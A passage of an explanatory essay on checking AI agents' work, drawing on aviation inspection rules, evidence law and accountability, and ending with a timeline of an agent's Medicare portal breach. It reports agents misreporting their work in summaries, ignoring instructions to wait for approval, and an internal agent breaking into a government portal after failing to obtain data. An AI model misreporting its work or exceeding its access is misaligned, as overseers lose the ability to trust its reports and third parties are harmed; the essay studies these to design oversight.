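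The maintenance manual divided the job into steps, but the airline's form treated it as one, so the shift manager recorded only that he had replaced the windscreen and that a functional check was satisfactory. That check tested the windscreen's heating. Before the aircraft took off with passengers, nobody tested whether the windscreen would stay in place.

### The same omission on three engines

Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 left Miami for Nassau on 5 May 1983 with 172 people on board. *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA* (NTSB, 1984), the US accident investigators' report, describes how the crew shut down one engine after an oil pressure warning and turned back. The other two engines then failed five minutes apart. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down and landed on it, with nobody hurt.

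Each engine had a magnetic plug in its oil system that collected metal particles, an early sign of wear. Mechanics regularly removed these plugs to inspect them. Before this flight, they had fitted the plugs on all three engines without the ring-shaped seals that keep the oil in. Having three engines protects passengers when one fails, but it gave little protection against a mistake that mechanics had made on all three.

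The NTSB also blamed supervisors, who had repeatedly failed to make mechanics follow the procedure, and managers, who had not properly assessed similar problems. A letter from the same investigation, NTSB (1984), reports 12 earlier incidents of oil loss in this engine model between September 1981 and May 1983. An engine was shut down in eight of them, and three of those eight involved the magnetic plug.

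If someone had inspected even one plug before a mechanic screwed it in, they would have seen that the seal was missing and had a reason to check the other two. The missing seal would have been much harder to notice once the plug was in place.

US rules now restrict this kind of repeated work on twin-engined aircraft that fly long routes far from an airport. An airline may not normally work on two similar critical systems during the same maintenance visit if an error could make one fail. If this is unavoidable, section 121.374 requires a different technician for each system, or one technician under the direct supervision of a second qualified person. In both cases, a qualified person must also test the systems on the ground. Two agents that run on the same model would be a poor substitute for two technicians.

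### An inspector who had helped with the work

Air Midwest Flight 5481 crashed just after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, on 8 January 2003, killing all 21 people on board. US investigators found that the elevator, the part of the tail that pitches the nose up or down, could not move through its full range. The aircraft was also loaded too heavily towards the tail, and the pilots could not bring the nose down.

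Two nights earlier, a mechanic had adjusted the elevator's cables, a job he had never done on this type of aircraft. The inspector training him agreed that he could skip some steps, including one that would probably have revealed the problem. The same inspector then did the required inspection. He had already decided that the shortened procedure was good enough, so he was unlikely to find fault with it.

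Section 121.371 bars anyone who "performed" the work from inspecting it, but this might not cover someone who trains a mechanic through a job. The CAA's guidance is clearer, because it treats whoever performs or supervises the task as responsible for it and requires a different person to inspect it.

A manager could easily end up in the inspector's position with an agent. Suppose the agent asks her during the run whether it can ignore receiving notes for the paper supplier, and she says yes. She has helped decide how the agent does the work, so someone else should inspect those invoices.

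### Required inspection items for the invoice job

The company should choose its required items before the run by asking what would happen if the agent got each action wrong and nobody noticed. How often the agent errs matters less for this list, because a rare error in a supplier's bank details could cost more than fifty small pricing errors.

| Required item | Why it is on the list | The agent stops before | What the inspector must see |
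|---|---|---|---|
| A change to a supplier's bank details | Later payments go to the new account | The change takes effect | The supplier's answer to a call, using the number in the signed contract |
| Corrections that total more than $100 on one invoice | The company may not recover an overpayment | The invoice joins the payment file | The original invoice, the order and the receiving note |
| A rule that the agent applies to more than ten invoices | One misunderstanding can spoil all of them | It uses the rule on the eleventh invoice | The rule, and the original documents for several of the ten |
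| A message that accepts a price or a debt | The supplier may hold the company to it | The mail gateway sends the message | The exact message and the order |
| The payment file | The bank may be unable to reverse a payment | The bank receives the file | The file itself, compared with the ledger and the inspected bank details |

The third item is there because of the bolts and the seals. An error of $40 on one invoice doesn't justify an inspection, but the same error on 500 invoices comes to $20,000. This item is the hardest to enforce, because the agent may not recognise that it is following a rule. A program could hold a supplier's invoices once the agent has made ten corrections of the same kind. This check would miss mismatches that the agent had accepted, so the manager still needs her random sample of the entries the agent left alone.

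Each stop must come while the inspector can still see the work. If the company pays the paper supplier's 23 invoices in one payment, the $72 overpayment on invoice 217 cannot be seen in the total, so the clerk should inspect the correction before the accounting system combines the invoices.

The CAA's advice on inspecting aircraft controls is a good guide for anyone checking an agent's bookkeeping. The inspector examines every part that was disconnected or disturbed, and checks that the controls work in the correct direction. An accounting entry can also go in the wrong direction. If a supplier sends a credit note for $120 and the agent enters it as a debt, the ledger overstates what is owed to the supplier by $240, even though the supplier, date and amount all match the document.

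Airlines must have *buy-back procedures* for reinspecting rejected work after someone corrects it. Likewise, when the clerk finds 36 boxes on the receiving note for invoice 217 and rejects the figure of $720, the agent changes it to $648 and the invoice goes back to the clerk before payment.

Airlines must also prevent the people who did the work from overruling the inspector. Under section 121.369, only the inspection unit's supervisors, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, can reverse the inspector's decision. Similarly, the team that runs the company's agent should not be able to release an invoice the clerk has rejected. The finance manager might have that power if she is in charge of both the team and the clerk, but since she chose the agent, the company should at least record her reasons whenever she overrules the clerk.

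The payment system has to enforce these stops, because Jing's tests showed that an instruction to wait for approval does not reliably stop an agent. The agent should have no account that can send the payment file or mark an inspection as complete.

### Time, habit and volume

Maintenance firms complained about the burden when Europe proposed its rules on critical tasks. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, rejected the complaint on the grounds that most of the proposal repeated existing requirements, but this doesn't show that the inspections were a small burden.

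For the invoice job, inspection time depends mainly on the length of the list. If a batch contains 15 required items and each takes ten minutes, the inspections take two and a half hours. Inspecting all 500 invoices at that rate would take more than 83 hours. The agent can also continue with other invoices while one awaits inspection, whereas an aircraft with a single uninspected item must stay on the ground.

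Some time pressure is unnecessary. British Airways did not need to fly the jet later on the day of the windscreen change, but the shift manager did the work himself that night to have the aircraft ready for a team booked to wash it in the morning. A company that always starts its agent a few hours before payments are due would put similar pressure on the clerk, and could avoid it by starting the agent a day earlier.

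A more serious objection is that people get used to signing. The British Airways shift manager had an exemplary record, but the AAIB thought it most unlikely that his lapses that night were isolated. Monthly checks, paperwork audits every six months and a visit from the regulator had found only minor problems at his base, because none of them directly monitored how shift managers worked. The AAIB cites two industrial studies that found 400 to 600 near misses for every serious accident. A careless habit can therefore last for years without causing an accident that would expose it.

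Accident reports can't show how often inspectors sign without looking, because investigators seldom examine flights that landed safely. But approvals without comment grew at the software company that He and colleagues studied, which suggests that the risk of this increases when agents produce more work for the same reviewers.

The payment system can make it harder for the clerk to sign without checking. For example, it could hide the agent's figure until she has entered the number of boxes from the receiving note. She might still type 40 without looking, because most deliveries are complete. The company could test for this by including a few invoices with known errors, as long as the system removes them before payment. If she approves them, her other signatures are poor evidence that she looked.

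The number of actions is a problem only if too many of them are required items. An agent may make 1,000 look-ups in a few minutes, but a look-up changes nothing, so the agent doesn't have to stop for an inspection. At ten minutes an item, one clerk can inspect 48 items in an eight-hour day. If the agent produces 200 a day, the company needs five clerks or a slower agent. It could also let a program do the inspections that only compare numbers, as long as the program reads the original records. It should not let items through uninspected because the queue is long. US rules require airlines to have procedures that ensure every required inspection takes place, including those interrupted by a shift change.

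A list of required items can also omit an important one. Even without the exemption for older aircraft, the manufacturer of the British Airways jet would not have expected its windscreens to count as vital points. The company should therefore review its list whenever the manager's sample includes an error that could have been expensive, even if the actual amount was small. Eastern had 12 such warnings before all three engines failed on one flight.

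## Why signatures and routine records count as evidence

An airline can question its inspector the morning after a repair, but if a court needs to know years later what he did, he may have died or moved abroad. Common-law courts generally exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts, because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it.

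American courts still accept many records from people who are not in court, either because a named person signed the record and risked punishment if it was false, or because a business made it routinely.

### Signing under penalty

An *attestation* is a signed statement in which a named party vouches for a fact and accepts consequences if it is false. Traditionally, the signer swore an oath before a notary or another official. Since 1976, section 1746 of title 28 of the US Code has let people in most federal matters replace the oath with a signed and dated written declaration that the statement is true "under penalty of perjury".

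The finance manager could use this form to state that she opened the receiving note for invoice 217 on 18 September and that it lists 36 boxes. If she knew it listed 40, a prosecutor could charge her with perjury, which carries up to five years in prison. The crime requires a material statement that the signer doesn't believe, so an honest misreading would not be perjury.

This kind of declaration is still hearsay at a trial, where the judge normally wants the witness in person. Judges mainly use declarations before trial, for example to decide whether a case needs one. For that purpose, the signer must have personal knowledge of the facts. The manager could not properly declare that the agent checked all 500 invoices, because she didn't see it check them.

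Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, by contrast, executives sign for work that they mostly did not do themselves. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify each annual and quarterly report. Section 302 requires them to state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Under section 906, an officer who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't comply faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the false certification is wilful.

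Proving what an officer knew can be difficult. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified against him. But the certification the act requires is a useful model for agents because it covers controls as well as figures. An officer could vouch for an agent's approval limit and change log without claiming to have watched the agent match invoices.

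### Does signing make people more honest?

Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, reported that people lied less on forms when they signed at the top instead of the bottom. In one of three experiments, drivers who signed an insurer's form at the top declared about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, although a higher figure could raise their premiums.

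In 2020, the same researchers and two others found no such effect in six new studies, one of which repeated an original experiment, this time with 1,235 people. A year later, the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurer's data. The mileages were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, with none higher, a pattern that a random-number generator produces but real driving doesn't. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021.

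That dispute was about where people sign. The evidence on whether a promise of honesty helps at all is mixed. Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues (2017) ran a trial with 627,242 taxpayers in Guatemala, some of whom saw an honesty declaration just before they filed online. The declaration had no effect on the average tax they declared. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people playing a game in which they could evade tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

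The wording of a declaration probably affects how honest people are, though games with small stakes are a poor guide to accounting fraud. Even without this effect, courts could justify accepting a signed declaration because the signature identifies someone they can punish if it is false. An AI agent can write the same declaration but can't be prosecuted for perjury.

### The five conditions for a routine record

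Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a party use a business record without calling the person who wrote it. The rule has five conditions, each with its own reason:

1. *Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time.* Memory fades, and people who only heard about an event may get it wrong. Courts usually require everyone who passed on the information to have had a business duty to do so. A bystander's story does not become reliable because a police officer writes it down.
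2. *The business kept the record in the course of a regular activity.* A company that manages its stock from delivery notes soon runs into trouble if they are wrong, so it has a reason to correct them.
3. *Making such records was a regular practice.* People get better at an entry they make every day, while someone may have written a one-off memo for a special purpose.
4. *A custodian or another qualified witness confirms the first three conditions, in court or in a signed certification.* The judge needs to know how the business makes its records, but the witness need not have seen the event.
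5. *The other side does not show that the source, the method or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.* Routine makes a record likely to be right, and this condition lets a judge exclude one that probably isn't.

The warehouse's receiving note for invoice 217 should meet all five conditions. The employee who counted the boxes filled it in when they arrived, as the warehouse does for every delivery, and the company uses the notes to manage its stock. The fourth condition combines the two grounds, because the custodian normally certifies the record under penalty of perjury.

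### A report made with a dispute in view

On the night of 25 December 1940, a train hit a car at a level crossing in Massachusetts. Two days later, the train's engineer gave a statement to an assistant superintendent of the railway and a state official. He died before the trial, and the railway offered his statement as a business record.

In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts that the statement was inadmissible, even if the railway interviewed its crews after every accident. The court wrote that such statements were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading", unlike payrolls and bills, which a railway needs to operate. If regular interviews were enough, any company could get its own version of events into evidence by having its staff write one down after each accident.

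The drafters of Rule 803(6) later treated this as mainly a question of motive, under the fifth condition. Judges can therefore accept accident reports from people who had less reason to slant them. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), an appeals court admitted a railway's reports on an injured brakeman. The employees who wrote them had not been involved in the accident, and the brakeman had no reason to sue them. The railway also used such reports for its safety work.

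### Records that no person wrote

Under the federal rules, only a person can make a hearsay statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. The prosecution used a Google Earth image with a pin at the coordinates of the arrest. The appeals court held that the pin would be hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it, but not if the program had placed it automatically.

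Nobody can cross-examine a program, so courts look at whether its process is reliable. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output with evidence that describes the process and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of coming to court. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copies of digital files. The person usually certifies that the copy and the original have the same hash, which shows only that the copy is exact.

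A judge can accept a record as authentic without deciding that it is true. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule's wording conflates authenticity with truth. In October 2025, the rulemaking committee's legal adviser (its "reporter") warned that repealing the rule could make it harder to authenticate simple machine output.

### Proposed Rule 707

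An AI system's output may be closer to an expert's opinion than to a pin on a map. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defence offers an AI-produced accounting report to show that the prosecution's theory doesn't fit the data. A human accountant giving the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, the rule on expert witnesses. But according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party offering an AI-enhanced accounting report today usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic.

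Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. It would apply Rule 702's four tests to machine-generated evidence that is offered without an expert but would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The evidence would have to help the judge or jury, use sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

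The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Much of the criticism concerned its scope. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence," taken literally, includes a computer printout. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports fears that the rule would make it harder to use ordinary location data and surveillance footage, and that only wealthy litigants could afford the technical experts. Other critics found the rule too narrow because it would not apply when a party denies having used AI.

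The law professor Andrea Roth suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. This wording would suit the invoice job well because it would probably cover the agent's statement that 487 invoices matched, but not a log entry that only records a tool call.

In May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June its parent committee returned the rule for further study. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. Expert panelists who spoke to the committee on 15 October still struggled to separate "AI-generated" evidence from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials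 as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that existing rules already cover most AI evidence, because experts must show that their AI tools are reliable. But he sees a gap in the rules for other witnesses. In his example, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin looks to the hearsay rule for a solution. If judges treated an AI system's assertions as hearsay, a company would need an exception, such as the one for business records, before it could use an agent's summary to prove what the agent did.

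### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's records in an English criminal court to show that the computer was operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to suspect an error from improper use. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary.

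Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* cites Paul Marshall's argument that the commission made a basic mistake by assuming that most computer errors are either visible to the operator or caused by what the operator typed.

Horizon, the accounting software that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make up any shortfall it showed. In 2015, for example, the software recorded an £8,000 cash delivery to a Scottish branch four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing.

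According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. In theory, the defendants could challenge the presumption, but they needed evidence that only the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, had. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have seen, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

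The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that the Horizon system was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had been unreliable. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an act of Parliament quashed most of the others in May 2024.

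The presumption was not the only cause. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* cites deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and notes that changing the presumption can't stop a party from misleading a court. Section 69 was also not a very demanding test. In *R v Shepherd* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's computerised tills were working. But section 69 would at least have required the Post Office to provide a witness to vouch for Horizon, and the defence could have asked that witness about bugs.

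### What England has done since 2025

Between January and April 2025, the ministry asked for views on the presumption. According to the Expert Witness Institute, it wanted any reform to cover only evidence that software generates, not evidence that a device merely captures or records.

Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in February to restore section 69, then withdrew it. In March, she proposed a milder version that would have let courts accept unchallenged computer evidence but otherwise required them to be reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported her, told the House that the minister seemed determined to act through court procedure rules instead. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too.

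According to Hansard, he also listed countries with stricter rules, taken from a letter the minister had sent him. In Germany, for example, a system must pass formal tests before courts rely on its output. Ministers had argued in earlier debates that a change would cause long delays because computer evidence is so common. Baroness Kidron replied that its widespread use was a reason not to leave it "above the law", according to Hansard.

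On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. It then approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debates (*Minutes*, 2026).

The draft is meant to promote compliance with existing law, including section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Under that section, if a machine's output depends on information that a person supplied, the party relying on the output must prove that the information was accurate. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the rules on computer evidence. None of these steps has removed the presumption.

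### Three records from the invoice job

Suppose the company pays the paper supplier $720 for invoice 217, and the two later argue about what the agent did. The company has the bank's record of the payment, the automatic log of the agent's tool calls, and the agent's closing summary.

| Record | Signature | Routine | Reliable process | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's payment entry | A bank employee can certify how the bank keeps its records | Yes | Yes | The bank sent $720 to a particular account |
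| Tool-call log | An engineer can certify how the scaffolding records calls | Only in part, since no person observed the calls | Yes, if tests show that it records them completely and correctly | The agent sent a command and received a result |
| Closing summary | Nobody can sign from personal knowledge | No | No, unless the company can show that the agent's summaries are accurate | The agent made these claims |

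The bank's entry counts as evidence mainly because it is routine. The bank makes one for every payment, and customers complain when an entry is wrong. The bank also has no stake in the argument over the paper. The entry doesn't prove that the company owed $720, because the bank only followed the company's instruction.

The tool-call log is only as reliable as the software that writes it. Logging every run is a good habit, but it won't correct a fault in that software. SWE-agent left tool calls out of its records in most of the runs that Dai and colleagues examined. Before an engineer signs a certificate, the company should run a known set of calls through the scaffolding and count how many appear in the log. The supplier would also need access to the results. Otherwise, like the subpostmasters, it couldn't check whether the records were reliable.

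The logged command that set invoice 217 to $720 is the act itself, so it is good evidence that the agent gave the command. But the agent's messages in the trace are assertions, so they need the same treatment as its summary.

The agent's summary qualifies neither as a signed declaration nor as a routine record. The manager could sign a declaration about the 101 invoices she checked herself, but if she signed the summary, she would be vouching for work she hadn't seen. The agent writes a summary after every run, which looks like a regular practice, but no person with knowledge supplied the information. The summary is still useful as evidence of what the agent reported to the company, and when.

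### Is the summary like the engineer's statement?

The engineer in *Palmer v. Hoffman* described his own conduct to people who might blame him for the accident. An agent is in a similar position when it writes a summary of its work, because the manager uses the summary to decide whether the work is finished. If training rewarded convincing summaries, as OverclaimBench suggests it may have, the agent was already under pressure to write a favourable account when it opened the first invoice. Writing a summary after every run wouldn't make the summaries stronger evidence, just as interviewing engineers routinely would not have made the engineer's statement admissible for the railway.

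On the other hand, the agent had no accident to explain and no job to lose. The manager also uses the summary to decide which invoices to pay and which suppliers to ring, which is part of the company's ordinary business, as running trains is part of a railroad's. Employees write reports to please their managers every day, and if courts excluded records for that reason alone, they would lose a great deal of useful evidence.

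This reply is fairly convincing about motive, but the fifth condition of Rule 803(6) also covers the method and circumstances of preparation. If the company's own agent wrote misleading reports as often as the agents in OverclaimBench did, that would be a good reason to distrust its summaries, whatever caused the errors.

In *Lewis v. Baker*, the people who wrote the reports had not been involved in the accident. This gives the manager another reason to have a separate program list the look-ups and corrections from the logs, since that program would have done none of the matching. The company could also test it as it would any other machine process.

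## Who answers for a record an agent made

A year after the company pays $720 for invoice 217, an outside accountant may want to know who decided on that amount. If a clerk corrected it, the accountant can question her, and her employer can discipline her if she lied. *Accountability* means being identifiable, open to questioning and subject to consequences for what one did or recorded. A company can identify an agent well enough by its account and model version, but it is much harder to question the agent or make it face consequences.

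### What accountability does for a record

Accountability supports a record in five ways, and an agent weakens some of them more than others.

- *It deters lies.* A clerk who falsely writes that she opened the receiving note risks her job, and someone who lies in a sworn declaration risks prison. An agent has neither a job nor liberty to lose. Its developer can penalise false reports during training, but only those that the developer detects.
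- *It prompts care.* A clerk who expects questions may count the boxes twice. The manager could tell the agent that an auditor will check its work, but she would have to test whether it then opens more documents or only words its report more carefully.
- *It lets someone ask later.* The clerk may remember that the supplier rang about a new price list. The agent can answer only from the trace, which the accountant could also read.
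- *It ties the record to proven competence.* An aircraft mechanic's signature comes with a certificate number. An agent's test results belong to a particular model, prompt and set of tools, and the account agent-04 may run on a different model next month.
- *It provides someone to pay.* The agent owns nothing, but clerks seldom pay for their mistakes either. A supplier that loses money because of an error can claim it from the company, whoever made the error.

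These effects come at different times. If the clerk dies before the accountant asks about invoice 217, nobody can question or discipline her, but her note is still good evidence because she expected to answer for it when she wrote it. The company can appoint someone to answer questions about an agent's work and pay for damage later. That person's fear of consequences can't make the agent careful, but it can affect how carefully they choose the agent and check its work.

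By the time the accountant asks, the developer may have retrained or retired the model. If the model is still available, the company can start a hundred copies of it, but none will have any memory of the job. Punishing one copy would be pointless, and blocking agent-04 doesn't stop the same model from working as agent-05. The company should at least find out how long the developer will keep the old version available, so that someone can run it on invoice 217 again and see whether it repeats the mistake.

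### The argument against an agent's word

These differences lead to a simple argument:

1. Readers trust a clerk's or a mechanic's record partly because they can question its maker, and because an employer, regulator or court can punish the maker for a false entry.
2. Nobody can question or punish an agent in a way that gives its record the same support.
3. An agent's record therefore lacks part of the support that readers are used to.

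The agent's record may still be true, and other evidence may support it. The conclusion applies mainly to what the agent itself writes, since the scaffolding records the tool calls.

Some philosophers think that a person's word supports a belief in a way that no other evidence can. Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. When a clerk tells her manager that 36 boxes arrived, she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. For Moran, this responsibility gives the manager a reason to believe her that is different in kind from ordinary evidence.

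A photograph, by contrast, can be evidence in its own right. *La parole donnée*, Boyer's (2019) review of Moran's later book, gives an example from the film *Blow-Up*, in which a photographer enlarges a picture and finds that he has accidentally photographed a murder. A court could accept the enlargement as evidence, and nobody would have to vouch for the murder, because the photographer didn't know about it when he took the picture.

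It is unclear whether an agent can tell anyone anything in Moran's sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* reports that philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony, and it mostly uses the rough formula that one party told another that something is so. An agent that writes "I opened the receiving note" is testifying by that formula. If testimony requires the speaker to assume responsibility, the agent probably isn't testifying, because nobody can hold it to the statement afterwards. Its sentence would then be more like the photograph, and the manager would have to ask how often such sentences are true.

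If the accountant challenges the manager about the 36 boxes, she can refer the accountant to the clerk who told her, but if only the agent told her, she has to defend the figure herself. She would lose this even if the agent were very reliable. Someone could argue that accountability matters only because it makes people more reliable, since a clerk's word is ordinary evidence too, and is good only if such clerks are usually right. A sufficiently reliable agent could then do without accountability, but the manager would still have no one to refer the accountant to.

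### Trusting a scale

The strongest objection to the argument is that people also trust instruments, which nobody can punish. Suppose a box of paper weighs 12 kilograms and the warehouse scale shows 432 kilograms for the supplier's delivery. The reading is excellent evidence that 36 boxes arrived and not 40, which would weigh 480 kilograms. An agent that can't be held accountable might be able to settle such a question too.

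People trust the scale because someone has calibrated it by weighing objects of known weight and recording the errors in its readings. The error is small and varies little between deliveries. A named employee also has to repeat the test and take the scale out of use if it fails. If the manager tests the scale herself, she doesn't need that employee. The outside accountant can't test the scale as it was last year, so he has to rely on someone who answers for its condition.

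Agents' error rates are much less stable than a scale's. Claude Fable 5 misreported its work far more often in OverclaimBench than in Anthropic's own test. A scale would be useless if its error changed that much depending on what it weighed.

The company could make an agent more like a scale by fixing the model version, giving the agent only one kind of invoice, testing it on invoices with known answers and naming an employee to repeat the tests after every change. The company could then trust the agent's entry "quantity matches" roughly as far as the test results justify. It could not test the agent's explanation of why it accepted an unusual price in the same way, because the company has no set of similar cases where the correct explanation is known.

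The blog post *The Entity That Acts Cannot Attest* argues that investigators trust an aircraft's flight recorder because it works independently of the pilot, and that no party should vouch for its own actions. This is too strict as a general rule, since airlines rely on mechanics who sign for their own work and can lose their certificates if they sign falsely. A company has no similar penalty to impose on an agent, so it needs independent records more than an airline does.

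### Only a person may sign

The programmers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, require a human to answer for an agent's code. Changes to the kernel carry a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a contributor certifies, under the project's Developer Certificate of Origin, their right to submit the code under the project's licence. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel documentation, states that AI agents "MUST NOT" add this line, because only humans can legally make that certification.

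The person who submits an agent's change must review all the generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own line and take full responsibility for the contribution. These duties go beyond the certificate. The assistant must never send a bug report or a fix itself. If it could not build or test a fix, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers already waste too much time on unverified reports.

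The Linux kernel's policy on AI code came out of a meeting of maintainers in 2025, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every change and that contributors should disclose their use of AI tools. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the policy, promised to write it down but not to enforce it. Enforcement would be difficult because the sign-off is one line of text, which an agent could type under a person's name.

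Contributors were also supposed to name the AI model they had used, in a line beginning "Assisted-by". Brauner (*coding-assistants*, July 2026) proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", arguing that the name advertised proprietary products and added little useful information. This is reasonable for maintainers who can read each change and hold its submitter to account. The finance manager has more use for the name, because she relies partly on the agent's past error rate, which applies only to the version she tested.

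Under the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, human authors also answer for whatever a chatbot wrote. In 2023, the committee added that authors should not list chatbots as co-authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. It already required every author to agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates questions about its accuracy.

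### When the signer had no control

A company could satisfy such a rule by having a clerk sign everything the agent produces. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why this can be unfair and dangerous. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

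One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite knowing about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began.

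Rules can assign blame in advance. Elish points out that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly, under its certification, if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's. A contract that requires the customer to review all of an agent's output has a similar effect, because the customer's reviewer becomes responsible for any mistake she misses.

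People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the operators couldn't have known about the fault, and partly because the accidents had been investigated for months before the story became public. She accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since society can't hold a machine accountable in the same way, but she objects to choosing the nearest person regardless of what that person could control.

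Her cases suggest when a clerk's signature on the agent's work would mean something:

- *She can see the evidence.* She needs the original invoice, order and receiving note, and not just the agent's figures.
- *She has enough time and knowledge.* If she has to sign 500 invoices in an eight-hour day, she has 58 seconds for each.
- *She can refuse.* She must be able to stop a payment without being punished for the delay.
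- *Her signature covers something specific.* "I compared the quantities on these three documents" is a statement she can defend, but a bare "approved" is not.
- *Other people answer for what they control.* If the manager's instruction left out receiving notes, the clerk should not take the blame for that.

If the company can't meet these conditions, it would be more honest to record that nobody checked the invoice, so that a reader at least knows it needs checking.

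### The company and the developer

The company that uses the agent is a better candidate to pay for mistakes than the clerk, because it has the money and chose to use the agent. In 2025, academics found references to nonexistent works in a $439,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for the Australian government. The report also misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged making limited use of generative AI, corrected the report and refunded part of the fee, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. The government had a contract with Deloitte, so it didn't need to know which system or employee had produced the references, but a refund doesn't help a reader who relied on the first version.

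The developer controls things the company can't, such as the model's training. Elish cites four obstacles to software accountability that Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996: many people contribute to each product, everyone treats bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software firms claim ownership without accepting liability. All four apply to agents. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, the companies that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects. Unless contracts divide this responsibility in advance, each party can blame another.

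### An apology for the Medicare breach

In June 2026, only the developer could answer for an agent's actions, because the agent was an internal OpenAI system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that a minister later released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

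| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that the agency responsible for Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness |
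| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

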